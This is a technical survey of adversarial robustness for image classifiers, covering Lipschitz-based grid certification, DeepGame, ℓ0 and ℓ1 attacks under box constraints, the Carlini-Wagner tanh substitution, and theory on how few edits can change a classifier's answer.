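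An adversarial example can lie in this gap. Suppose the margin at a number z is 0.82 − z, and the two scores each have a constant of 0.5. The condition here requires a margin of at least 0.1. The margins at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 are 0.52, 0.32 and 0.12, so all three satisfy it, but the answer still changes at 0.82, inside the region.

There are two simple repairs. The first is to use a full diagonal instead of half. This works because rounding each number towards its starting value always gives a grid input inside the region and moves each number by less than τ. The largest permitted step is then half as big, about 0.009 in the MNIST example. The second repair is to also test grid inputs up to half a diagonal outside the region. In the example this adds 0.1 and 0.9, and the test at 0.9 reveals the new answer.

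The error bound in Theorem 1 holds despite the gap, because the inputs that the lemma does not cover all lie within half a diagonal of the edge. Even without a repair, the tests prove that the answer is constant up to a distance of r − d(k,τ)/2 from the starting input, which is 0.25 in the example.

A similar gap can occur near the limits of the domain, where a value can be more than τ/2 from every valid grid value, however large r is. Clipping closes this gap if the program also checks the condition at the clipped inputs.

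### What the theorem can certify

Wu and colleagues present Theorem 1 as a way to estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but its condition is so strict that it almost never holds when the region contains one.

To see why, draw a straight line from α to an adversarial example in the region. The scores change continuously along the line, so at some point two classes tie for the highest score. Unless this point is in the gap near the edge, some grid input lies within half a diagonal of it. The margin at the tie is zero, so the margin at that grid input can be at most (L₁ + L₂) × d(k,τ)/2, while the condition requires it to be at least this large.

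A tie can exist while the condition holds only in a borderline case, where the tie is exactly half a diagonal from the nearest grid input and the margin changes at the fastest rate the constants allow. For example, if the input is a single number, a tie at 0.6 can lie midway between grid inputs at 0.5 and 0.7 that both have a margin of exactly 0.1. In every other case, a grid input near the tie has too small a margin, so the condition fails.

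For MNIST under ℓ2, an even shorter argument works without the constants. Half a diagonal is 14τ and neighbouring grid inputs are only τ apart, so if a grid input is an aggregator and gets the original answer, all its neighbours must get that answer too. Single steps connect α to every grid input in the region, so if they are all aggregators, none of them is adversarial.

Apart from borderline cases, then, the theorem certifies that a region is safe but does not estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. However, for any radius smaller than that distance, a small enough τ satisfies the condition, provided no two classes tie within that radius. Proofs for larger and larger regions can therefore approach the true distance from below, although the size of the grid makes this difficult. A search for adversarial examples approaches it from above.

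Wu and colleagues acknowledge that none of this applies to an ℓ0 budget, because shrinking τ does not shrink the ℓ0 error. Proofs about edits to a few pixels therefore need other methods.

### Minimal manipulations

Huang and colleagues' earlier condition requires manipulations to be minimal and does not use a Lipschitz constant. Each manipulation defines a small box whose opposite corners are the inputs before and after it. The manipulation is minimal if no finer manipulations lead to an input in the box with an answer found at neither of those corners. The search must try every available manipulation at each input it visits, and the boxes must together cover the region.

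Two theorems connect such a search with the safety of the whole region:

- Theorem 1: if every input in the region gets the same answer, the search finds no change of answer, whatever manipulations it uses.
- Theorem 2: if the search finds no change of answer and all its manipulations are minimal, every input in the region gets the same answer.

Huang and colleagues let a manipulation change several dimensions at once because single-dimension edits would shrink the boxes to line segments, and a finite set of segments cannot cover even a square. Their manipulations can raise, lower or leave alone each of m chosen dimensions, which gives 3ᵐ − 1 possible changes, or 26 for three dimensions. Wu and colleagues can use single-dimension edits because the balls around grid inputs cover the space between these segments.

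Theorem 2 has a weakness that testing alone cannot remove. Suppose a classifier answers "dark" at 0.2 and at 0.5 but "light" between 0.3 and 0.4. The step from 0.2 to 0.5 is not minimal, but testing only its two ends would not show this. Huang and colleagues concede that computing minimal manipulations is impractical, so they instead refine the manipulations from one layer of the network to the next. In practice they also accept limited precision, because exact calculations led to steps too small to be usable.

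A Lipschitz constant can extend a grid check to the inputs between grid points, because it limits how fast the margin can change. If the margin changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and is 0.2 at input 0.2 and 0.15 at input 0.5, the answer is the same everywhere between them, because the safe distances of 0.2 and 0.15 add up to more than the gap of 0.3. With margins of 0.1 at both ends, the middle third would remain uncertain.

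For images with 256 levels per colour value, no such constant is needed, because no valid image lies between two images that differ by one level in a single colour value.

### Searching the grid as a game

Because the grid is too large to test in full, Wu and colleagues built a tool, DeepGame, that gradually tightens lower and upper bounds on the answer. It first divides the input dimensions into groups called features, for example by how strongly each pixel affects the network's scores. It then searches by playing a game in which Player I chooses a feature and Player II changes one dimension in it by one step. They repeat this until the network's classification changes or the input leaves the region. To find the maximum safe radius, both players try to minimise the distance to an adversarial example.

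Monte Carlo tree search provides the upper bounds by playing many games partly at random and exploring the more promising opening moves further. If a game ends with an adversarial example, the maximum safe radius is no larger than that example's distance from the original input. Playing more games can lower this bound but never raise it.

For the lower bounds, DeepGame uses A*, which always continues the search from the input with the lowest estimated total distance. This estimate is the distance already covered plus the safe distance at that input, g/(L₁ + L₂). DeepGame tests all inputs up to a given number of steps from the start, and if none is adversarial, it raises the lower bound.

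In arguing for these bounds, Wu and colleagues add up distances along a route and assume that all inputs the same number of steps away are equally distant. This is correct under ℓ1 if every step leads away from the start, but not under ℓ2. Under ℓ2, one step in each of two dimensions leads to an input about 1.41τ away, while two steps in the same dimension lead to one 2τ away. If every grid input up to m steps away has been tested, any untested grid input is at least √(m + 1) × τ from the start under ℓ2, ignoring clipping.

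In the experiments published in 2018, the upper bound on the maximum safe radius for one MNIST image of a 4 was 2.84 under ℓ2, more than 200 times the lower bound of 0.012. The lower bound rises slowly because the number of inputs grows rapidly with distance from the image. In 784 dimensions, up to 1,568 inputs are one step away and about 1.2 million are two steps away. An iteration of the A* search took minutes at first and could take hours once the tree had grown. When Wu and colleagues allowed changes to more features of the same image but kept the number of search steps fixed, the gap between the bounds widened.

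DeepGame can also play a competitive version, in which Player I tries to keep Player II away from adversarial examples. This measures how robust the most robust feature is. For a CIFAR-10 ship image with ten features, the results indicated that at least one feature was still robust at an ℓ2 distance of 0.48 and that none was robust beyond 1.75.

The tool was better at finding adversarial examples than at ruling them out. Wu and colleagues compared it with five other tools on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a ten-minute limit, and measured the average number of pixels each tool changed.

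| Tool | MNIST, pixels changed | CIFAR-10, pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 2.86 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 7.07 | 3.52 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 2.62 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 19.61 |

For this comparison, DeepGame deliberately inflated its distance estimates to reach adversarial examples sooner, which gave up any guarantee that they were the closest.

Wu and colleagues also tested a network that had won a competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard-camera photographs. Its inputs had 37,632 dimensions, and changing an average of 4.85 of them was enough to change the classification. On 500 images that the network did not classify as green, DeepGame changed every classification to green, with an average ℓ0 distance of 3.23. These distances are upper bounds on robustness and were obtained without using the grid theorem.

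### Why a bounded domain matters

A ball of finite radius contains finitely many grid inputs even if the domain has no limits. The limits are needed for a finite grid only if the region is the whole domain. They matter more for keeping the Lipschitz constant finite, which the argument requires.

The function z² has no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole number line, because its slope grows without limit as z increases. If z must stay between 0 and 1, the slope is at most 2, so 2 is a valid constant.

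Many network layers have finite Lipschitz constants even without limits on the input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists the constants for common types. Under ℓ2, the constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, has a constant of 1/2, although earlier work gave it as 1. Such corrections matter for grids because halving all the constants doubles the largest permitted τ.

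But transformers, the networks behind most language models, use attention layers to combine information from different tokens. Each output is a weighted average whose weights depend on products of the numbers in the input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that if the inputs are unlimited, standard attention has no finite constant under any ℓp distance with p from 1 to infinity. As with z², this is because the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

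On a bounded set the constant is finite, and *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that it grows at most like the square root of the number of tokens. Luo and colleagues give the bound explicitly. For 100 tokens of length at most 1, and weight tables that do not stretch their inputs, the bound is about 39. If the tokens can have length 10, it rises to about 3,470. The limits of the domain therefore determine both whether a grid can work and how fine it would have to be.

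*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that requiring bounded inputs is not very restrictive in practice, because the input space is finite. For a language model, the set of embeddings in the vocabulary table is finite. But changing a single number in an embedding produces a vector that is not in the table, so a proof about such edits needs explicit limits on the numbers.

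Wu and colleagues go too far when they state that all networks with bounded inputs have finite Lipschitz constants. The square root of z has an unlimited slope near 0, even on the range from 0 to 1. Layer normalisation, a common transformer component, has a similar problem in its pure form because it divides by the spread of the numbers in a token, which can approach zero.

### Lipschitz certificates in 2025 and 2026

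A network's Lipschitz constant may be known to be finite while its value is still unknown. The easiest way to estimate it is to multiply the constants of all the layers, but the product can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first number and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4.

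Luo and colleagues describe a trade-off among the more accurate methods. Some estimate the Lipschitz constant by sampling slopes, which is fast but gives no guarantee. Others solve an optimisation problem to find it. One of these, LipMIP, is exact for ReLU networks on bounded domains but takes much more computation.

Much recent research avoids the problem by designing networks whose constant is small from the outset. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of this work. The usual approach is to force every layer to have a constant of at most 1, so that the product is at most 1 too. A single run of the network then gives a certificate, which is a distance within which the answer cannot change. If L is the constant of the whole list of scores under ℓ2, the certified distance is

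margin/(√2 × L).

With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, this is about 0.35. Adding separate constants of 1 for the two classes, as Wu and colleagues do, would give only 0.25. The improvement comes from limiting the changes in all the scores jointly.

This method tests only the starting input, so it needs no grid. Training enlarges the region by rewarding wide margins while the constant stays fixed. A wide margin alone guarantees little. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image for which an ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 but changes its answer at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. For the same image, a network with a constant of 1 has a certified distance of about 0.24.

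Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks up to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. They report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given distance. The table shows their largest models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Images | ℓ2 distance | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
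| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The ImageNet figures come from two models, each trained for one of the distances. At a distance of 1, the best earlier network in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2%. Certified accuracy has therefore improved, but certification still considerably reduces ordinary accuracy on large photographs.

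LipNeXt borrows design ideas from transformers but replaces attention with an operation that shifts parts of the image sideways and has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified for distances comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier. All these certificates assume exact arithmetic, and Murray (2026) shows in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding in a real computer can make them false.

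Certificates of this kind suit small changes to many dimensions better than large changes to a few. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 distance of 36/255 allows a change of about 0.65 levels in each of the 3,072 colour values, or of 36 levels in one. Moving t values from 0 to 1 is a distance of √t, so a certificate covering every possible edit of ten dimensions would need to extend to about 3.16, more than three times the largest distance in the table.

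## How do the limits of the domain restrict what a few edits can do?

An edit budget limits how many input numbers may change but not how far each may move. A linear score multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so if the third weight is 7, raising the third number by 100 raises the score by 700. In an unbounded domain, one edit to any dimension with a nonzero weight can therefore give the score any value.

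### An edit budget without a box

Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, study this problem for two equally common classes whose inputs form overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Without tampering, the best classifier is linear. If an adversary may change a single number in the input by any amount, every linear classifier fails. Delgosha and colleagues give their error rate as 1/2, but by the paper's own definition, which counts an error whenever some permitted edit produces a wrong answer, the rate is 1. A classifier that always gives the same answer does better, with an error rate of 1/2.

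One remedy is to leave out extreme values. For a budget of k edits, the classifier multiplies each input value by its weight, discards the k largest and k smallest products, and adds up the rest. Suppose the products are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and k = 1. The truncated sum is 3 + 4 + 5 = 12. If an adversary replaces the 2 with a million, the classifier discards the million and the 3, so the sum rises only to 4 + 5 + 6 = 15. No single edit can push the sum above 15 or below 9.

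*Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) proves that, as the number of dimensions d grows, a truncated sum performs as well as if there were no adversary, provided the adversary can edit at most about √d dimensions. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) builds the same operation into neural networks.

Delgosha and colleagues also go too far in stating that every piecewise linear classifier, including every ReLU network, fails completely under an ℓ0 budget. The truncated sum is a counterexample, since it is piecewise linear. A ReLU network can also clip its own inputs by computing ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), which equals z between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it. A network that first clips every input this way behaves as if its domain were a box.

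### The largest-contributions rule

In a box, each dimension can change a linear score by only a limited amount. Suppose number i starts at xᵢ, has weight wᵢ and must stay between aᵢ and bᵢ. Moving it to yᵢ changes the score by

wᵢ × (yᵢ − xᵢ).

The change in the score grows or shrinks steadily as yᵢ moves, so its extremes are at the limits aᵢ and bᵢ. Changing yᵢ lowers the score most when yᵢ is set to its lower limit if the weight is positive, or to its upper limit if the weight is negative.

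Each edit's contribution to the score is independent of the others, so the lowest score that t edits can reach is the starting score plus the t most negative contributions, and the highest is the starting score plus the t most positive ones. Setting the edited dimensions to their corner values reaches these scores exactly.

*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) gives an example with weights (2, −3, 7) and a starting input of (−0.3, 0, 0.65), where each input value can range from −1 to 1. The starting score is −0.6 + 0 + 4.55 = 3.95.

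| Dimension | Weight | Start | Largest decrease | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.3 | 1.4, by moving to −1 | 2.6, by moving to 1 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 3, by moving to 1 | 3, by moving to −1 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.65 | 11.55, by moving to −1 | 2.45, by moving to 1 |

One edit can lower the score to 3.95 − 11.55 = −7.6, and two can lower it to −10.6. A third can lower it by only 1.4 more, to −12, the lowest score anywhere in the box.

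The third dimension has by far the largest weight, but it's the worst choice for raising the score with one edit because it starts only 0.35 below its upper limit. Editing the second dimension, which has a weight of −3, can raise the score by 3. Choosing dimensions by weight alone can waste edits, because the most an edit can change the score depends on the weight multiplied by the room left to move.

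If the budget counts colour pixels, each pixel's best contribution is the sum of the best contributions of its three colour values. This can change which edit is best. Suppose the values of one pixel can add 3, 0 and 0 to a score, and those of another can add 2 each. The best edit to a single dimension is in the first pixel and adds 3, but the best edit to a single pixel is to the second and adds 6.

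For a linear classifier, the rule determines whether t edits can change the predicted class. That class's margin over each other class is also a linear score, whose weights are the differences between the two classes' weights, so one can calculate how low t edits can push each margin. Picking the edits one at a time, always taking the largest remaining contribution, still gives the best possible set.

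Neither shortcut works for networks in general. A unit that computes ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1) from two numbers between 0 and 1 outputs 0 at (0, 0). Raising either number alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, but raising both makes it 1. A search that judged single edits by their immediate effect would have no basis for choosing either. A network's score can also peak at an input value between the limits, so the best edit may not set the input to a corner value. Verifiers can still use the rule by applying it to linear functions that bound a network's scores.

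Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended the rule to colour images and to boxes with any limits. They credit two groups with earlier versions, both from 2020, for greyscale images with pixel values from 0 to 1.

A similar problem arises in robust optimisation, which looks for plans that still work when some of the numbers behind them are wrong. According to *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015), Bertsimas and Sim argued in 2004 that the uncertain coefficients in a constraint are unlikely to all take their worst values at once, so they protected plans against changes in at most Γ of them. In the version that *Robust Optimization Approaches for Portfolio Selection* (2020) describes, each coefficient can rise as far as it can fall, and the worst case is again the largest total effect that changing Γ of them can have. Image values, by contrast, can usually move further in one direction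 than in the other.

### Why the starting position matters

An input value at a limit of its range can change in only one direction. The background pixels of an MNIST digit, for example, are at 0, their lower limit, so an edit can only brighten them. If such a pixel has a negative weight, no edit to it can raise the score.

The next table uses the same weights and box as the example but adds a second starting input, (0, 1, −1), with a score of −10. In this input, the second number is at its upper limit and the third is at its lower limit.

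| Edits allowed | Scores reachable from (−0.3, 0, 0.65) | Scores reachable from (0, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.95 | −10 |
| 1 | −7.6 to 6.95 | −12 to 4 |
| 2 | −10.6 to 9.55 | −12 to 10 |
| 3 | −12 to 12 | −12 to 12 |

Three edits can reach every point in the box from any starting input, but what one edit can do depends heavily on the starting input. From (0, 1, −1), for example, a single edit can raise the score by 14 but lower it by only 2, because the second and third numbers are already at the values that make the score lowest.

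### Limiting the total change instead

An ℓ1 budget limits the total size of the changes, and the box affects the best choice in a different way under this budget. Suppose the changes to (−0.3, 0, 0.65) may total at most 1, and the aim is to raise the score. Without a box, it would be best to use the whole budget on the third number, which has the largest weight. This would raise the score by 7 but move the number to 1.65, outside its range.

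Inside the box, the third number can rise by only 0.35, which adds 2.45. The best use of the remaining 0.65 of the budget is to lower the second number, which adds another 1.95, for a total of 4.4. An attacker who ignored the box and then clipped the third number to 1 would gain only 2.45 and leave almost two thirds of the budget unused.

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) proves the general rule, which is to move each dimension to its limit in decreasing order of absolute weight until the budget runs out. The last dimension moves only as far as the remaining budget allows. Under an ℓ1 budget, the order depends only on weight because a unit of change uses the same amount of budget in every dimension. An ℓ0 budget limits how many dimensions change, regardless of how far each one moves, so the order also depends on how much room each dimension has to move.

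Croce and Hein apply this to projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeats two operations. It first takes a step meant to increase the network's error, weighting each dimension by the slope of the error in that dimension. It then projects the result onto the permitted set, replacing it with the nearest input that lies in both the ℓ1 ball and the box. Croce and Hein show that ignoring the box impairs both operations.

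With an ℓ1 budget of 12, a common choice for CIFAR-10, the best step without the box constraint changes one number by 12, even though each number can only range from 0 to 1. With the constraint, the best step from a random image changes about 24.7 numbers on average. A random number between 0 and 1 can move by 0.5 on average in either direction, so we would expect a budget of 12 to change roughly 24 numbers.

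### Projecting onto the permitted set

Two earlier attacks approximated the projection by first finding the nearest point in the ℓ1 ball and then clipping it to the box. The result is always a permitted input, but it can leave much of the budget unused.

Take the input (0.8, 0.5) in [0,1]², with an ℓ1 budget of 0.4, and suppose a step leads to (1.5, 0.8). The two numbers have risen by 0.7 and 0.3, or 1.0 in total, which exceeds the budget. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball shrinks every change by the same amount and sets any change smaller than that to zero. Here, shrinking both by 0.3 leaves changes of 0.4 and 0, which lead to (1.2, 0.5). Clipping to [0,1]² then gives (1, 0.5), which uses only half the budget and leaves the second number unchanged from the original input.

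The exact method takes the limits into account while it shrinks the changes. If uᵢ is the value after the step and γᵢ is the room between xᵢ and the limit in the direction of the step, the size of the new change is

max(0, min(|uᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, γᵢ)),

where λ is the same for all dimensions. If capping the changes at γᵢ is enough to meet the budget, λ is 0. Otherwise, λ takes the value that makes the changes add up to the budget exactly. In the example λ is 0.1, both changes become 0.2 and the result is (1, 0.7), which spends the whole budget and is closer to (1.5, 0.8).

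Croce and Hein prove that the approximation never lands farther from the starting input than the exact projection, and usually lands closer. An attack that uses the approximation therefore has trouble exploring the outer parts of the permitted set. The exact projection takes little extra time, because a program can find λ by sorting.

The problem is most serious for ℓ1 because its usual budget is much larger. Croce and Hein compare a budget of 12 for ℓ1 with 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. An ℓ1 ball of radius 12 extends 12 units along each dimension, where the allowed range has length 1, while an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 extends only about 0.03. For ℓ∞, clipping after the projection gives the exact answer, because the ball is a box and each dimension can be handled separately.

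### How much the correction gained

Croce and Hein built these ideas into an attack called ℓ1-APGD, which first changes a fifth of all dimensions at each step and later changes fewer. They compared it with SLIDE, an earlier ℓ1 attack that changes a fixed share of the dimensions at every step. The table shows robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classified correctly after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Each attack ran for 100 iterations on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ1 budget of 12.

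| Distance used in training the network to resist attacks | SLIDE | ℓ1-APGD |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 66.6% | 61.3% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 53.2% | 49.7% |
| ℓ2 | 32.3% | 27.1% |
| ℓ∞ | 19.7% | 13.1% |

ℓ1-APGD also adapts its step size and the number of dimensions it changes, so not all of this gain comes from the box. When Croce and Hein changed only the projection, the exact version improved the attacks in almost all cases, though it improved SLIDE only slightly. Older attacks could also find most of the same adversarial examples with more computation. For the network trained on all three distances, five older attacks combined reduced robust accuracy to 46.8%. Croce and Hein's set of attacks, which includes ℓ1-APGD, reduced it to 46.5% with less than half the computation.

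The new attack made a larger difference in training. Earlier attempts to train networks on ℓ1 attacks alone had largely failed, and one resulted in a robust accuracy below 8%. A network trained with ℓ1-APGD reached about 60%, compared with about 52% for the best earlier network. Croce and Hein suspect that the older attacks' examples varied too little in how many dimensions they changed, but they have no final explanation.

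Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, apply the same idea to budgets measured by ℓp distances with p between 1 and 2. The attack they use changes each dimension by either the room left in that dimension or an amount that grows with the size of the slope, whichever is smaller. They found that values of p from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise between changing few pixels strongly and spreading the change smoothly over the image.

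Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, keep the ℓ1 budget but also narrow the domain by capping how far any one number may move from its starting value. A cap of 1 has no effect in [0,1], where no number can move farther than that. In 18 tests on networks without special training against attacks, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of each attack's original success. The attacks made up for the smaller changes by spreading them over more dimensions. An attacker with an ℓ0 budget can't compensate this way, because the cap reduces the most each dimension can contribute and the budget doesn't allow edits to more dimensions.

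On a CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255, Shirian and colleagues also compared attacks that respected the cap throughout with attacks that ignored it until the end and then clipped the result.

| Attack | Success with clipping at the end | Success with the cap throughout |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-APGD | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| FMN | 3.8% | 91.9% |

FMN searches for the smallest change that moves an input into another class. Its examples barely cross into that class, so any reduction in the change tends to move them back out. This probably explains why clipping makes almost all of them fail.

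Some other results show that the attacks miss adversarial examples. On one ImageNet transformer, ℓ1-APGD's success rate rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, even though every change allowed under the cap was also allowed without it. Success depended more on large individual changes in some networks trained to resist attacks. For two networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, even the loosest cap, 64/255, reduced ℓ1-APGD's success rate by more than 5% of its original value.

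### Clipping, projection and the tanh substitution

If the box is the only constraint, clipping an input is the same as projecting it onto the box, because the nearest point in the box has each number at its nearest valid value. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that works, so they had no fixed distance budget to enforce. They compared three ways to keep pixels between 0 and 1.

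The most direct way to keep an image within the allowed range is to clip it after every step. Carlini and Wagner warn that this can work poorly with search methods that carry momentum from one step to the next, because clipping changes the image without adjusting the momentum.

Another option is to let the numbers leave the range and clip them only when passing them to the network. Values of 1.3 and 1.4 then have the same effect as 1. The network's scores have zero slope in that dimension above 1, so the slope gives the search no information about whether lowering the number below 1 would help.

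The third option is to search over a different set of numbers. Each pixel value p is calculated from an unrestricted number v by the formula

p = (tanh(v) + 1)/2,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Every v gives a valid pixel, so no clipping is necessary. Later work still uses this substitution, including *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025).

| v | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
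|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.99995 |

The pixel value can approach 0 or 1 but never reach either. Near these limits, a small change in v moves the pixel less. At a pixel value of 0.99, it moves the pixel about a twenty-fifth as far as it does at 0.5. A pixel that starts at exactly 0 or 1 has no corresponding v. Carlini and Wagner say they scale by slightly more than 1/2 to avoid dividing by zero.

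In their tests on MNIST, the choice among the three methods made only a modest difference. With the objective that worked best, all three succeeded every time. The table shows the average ℓ2 size of the changes needed to make the network give a particular wrong answer.

| Wrong answer sought | Clipping after each step | Clipping only for the network | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The easiest | 1.95 | 2.18 | 1.94 |
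| A random one | 3.41 | 4.11 | 3.47 |
| The hardest | 5.89 | 7.50 | 6.03 |

For a linear score, the best edits set each edited dimension to the minimum or maximum of its range, which the tanh substitution can approach but never reach. In an image file with 256 levels, this gap disappears at the maximum once v, the variable inside the tanh, exceeds about 3.12, because the pixel value then rounds to the top level.

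## How few edits should suffice, according to theory?

Two lines of theory estimate how few edits can mislead a classifier. The first predicts that about one edit per class is enough, but it allows the edited numbers to take any value. The second keeps every number within its range and predicts that the edits needed grow with the square root of the number of dimensions. It assumes that the numbers in an input vary independently, which is not true of photographs.

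### Crossing flat boundaries

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) begins with a simplified classifier that computes m linear expressions from the input and checks whether each is positive or negative. Each expression equals zero on a flat boundary, or hyperplane, and these boundaries divide the inputs into cells, one for each pattern of signs. The classifier assigns one class to each cell, and many cells can share the same class. Twenty boundaries can create 2²⁰ cells, slightly more than a million.

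Raising one input number changes all m expressions, each in proportion to that number's weight in it. By Theorem 1, k edits can move any input into a chosen cell if some combination of changes to at most k dimensions raises every expression that is positive in that cell and lowers every expression that is negative there. The proof scales up these edits, which scales up the changes in the expressions proportionally until they exceed the starting values in size.

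For example, suppose A = x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.5 and B = 0.6 − x₂, and the target is the cell where A is positive and B is negative. At the starting point (0.2, 0.5), A is −1.3 and B is 0.1. Raising x₂ increases A and decreases B, so one edit is enough if x₂ can exceed 1.15. In the box [0,1]², x₂ cannot exceed 1, and reaching the target takes at least two edits, for instance to (0.6, 1).

To estimate when suitable combinations exist, Shamir and colleagues treat the weights as random and equally likely to be positive or negative. Editing one dimension can then produce two patterns of changes, one by raising the number and one by lowering it. Editing two dimensions can produce 2m patterns, depending on the ratio between the edits. The table applies this kind of count to 20 boundaries. Its last column gives the number of dimensions at which all possible choices together produce at least 2²⁰ patterns,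 one for each cell.

| Edits | Patterns per choice of dimensions | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 524,288 |
| 2 | 40 | 230 |
| 3 | 382 | 27 |

Shamir and colleagues estimate that one edit should suffice when the input has about a million dimensions, and two edits when it has about 250. The one-edit figure is about a million because they do not count raising and lowering a dimension separately.

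The count is optimistic because different choices often produce the same pattern. When Shamir and colleagues tried all pairs of dimensions in a random example with n = 250, the pairs covered about 35% of the patterns. They would have expected about 70% if the pairs were uncorrelated. Coverage rises quickly towards 100% as n increases, so their statement that two edits typically link any two of a million cells is fair for inputs with many more than 250 dimensions.

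They also give an example in which getting from one cell to another means changing all n dimensions, because the first cell requires every number to be below 1 and the second requires every number to be above 2. Defining these two cells takes 2n boundaries, or 1,568 for an MNIST image, so the example does not conflict with the estimates for 20 boundaries.

### Following a path of scores

A ReLU network is linear in pieces. Near most inputs its scores are linear functions of the input numbers, and the functions change only where a ReLU unit switches on or off. Shamir and colleagues use this to argue that about m edits can lead from any input x to any answer, where m is now the number of classes. Their method has four steps:

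1. Choose any input y that gets the desired answer, and record how the m scores change along the straight line from x to y.
2. Choose m input dimensions of x and freeze all the others.
3. Solve m equations in m unknowns to find how the free numbers must change for the scores to follow the recorded path.
4. Move until a ReLU unit switches or the path bends, then solve the new equations, and repeat until the scores equal those of y.

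The result has the same scores as y but differs from x in at most m dimensions. The free numbers may have changed thousands of times and moved a long way, but the ℓ0 distance cannot exceed m. The argument would fail under ℓ2 because the changes would add up.

The search can get stuck. When a unit switches, the new equations may send the search straight back across the boundary it has just reached. One extra free dimension normally lets the search get past the boundary, which is why the final estimate is m + 1. The steps can also become shorter and shorter, so that the search never gets beyond some point on the path. Shamir and colleagues could not rule this out and list it as an open question, so m + 1 remains an unproven estimate.

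They tested the estimate on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 256 units, which classified 95.72% of the test images correctly. With ten classes, the predicted number of edits is 11. They chose the 11 of the 784 pixels that vary most across the training images and ran 1,000 randomised searches. Many searches failed, but others found changes to those pixels that made the network classify a 7 as each of the other nine digits. When the 7 was changed to a 3, all ten scores matched the target's to two decimal places. With 10 pixels, no search succeeded.

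Matching ten scores is much harder than changing the answer, which only requires another score to become the highest. The failure with 10 pixels therefore does not mean that ten edits can't change this network's answer. The success with 11 pixels also does not show that 11 edits are enough when pixel values must stay in range, because the method does not enforce that limit.

### What happens to this argument in a box

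Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not apply directly to images. They suggest that an attacker could keep values within range by changing more dimensions by smaller amounts, but they do not say how many more.

The number of classes alone cannot determine how few edits suffice. Suppose a classifier calls an MNIST-sized image "light" if its 784 pixel values add up to more than 392, and "dark" otherwise. Starting from an all-black image, one edit of unlimited size is enough to change the classification. If values must stay between 0 and 1, each edit adds at most 1 to the sum, so the change takes 393 edits, whereas the estimate for two classes would be three.

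If a network clips its own inputs to the range from 0 to 1, raising a free number past 1 no longer changes the network's scores, and the equations in step 3 may have no solution. Shamir and colleagues dismiss unsolvable equations as having zero probability because a random table of weights almost never produces them, but switched-off units can remove a number's influence entirely even when the weights are random.

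They also conclude that adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, should not affect whether few-edit examples exist, because it changes neither the number of classes nor the network's piecewise linearity. This conclusion does not follow when inputs are confined to a box, because training can reduce how much any one input value can contribute to the scores.

### Random inputs with independent dimensions

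The other line of theory uses a phenomenon that mathematicians call concentration of measure. Suppose that each of the n numbers in an input is random, and that knowing some of them reveals nothing about the others. Let S be any set of inputs, such as those that a classifier gets wrong, and let μ(S) be the probability that a random input belongs to S. Let S_b be the set of inputs from which at most b edits lead to a member of S. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, use a bound by the mathematician Michel Talagrand:

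μ(S_b) ≥ 1 − exp(−b²/n)/μ(S).

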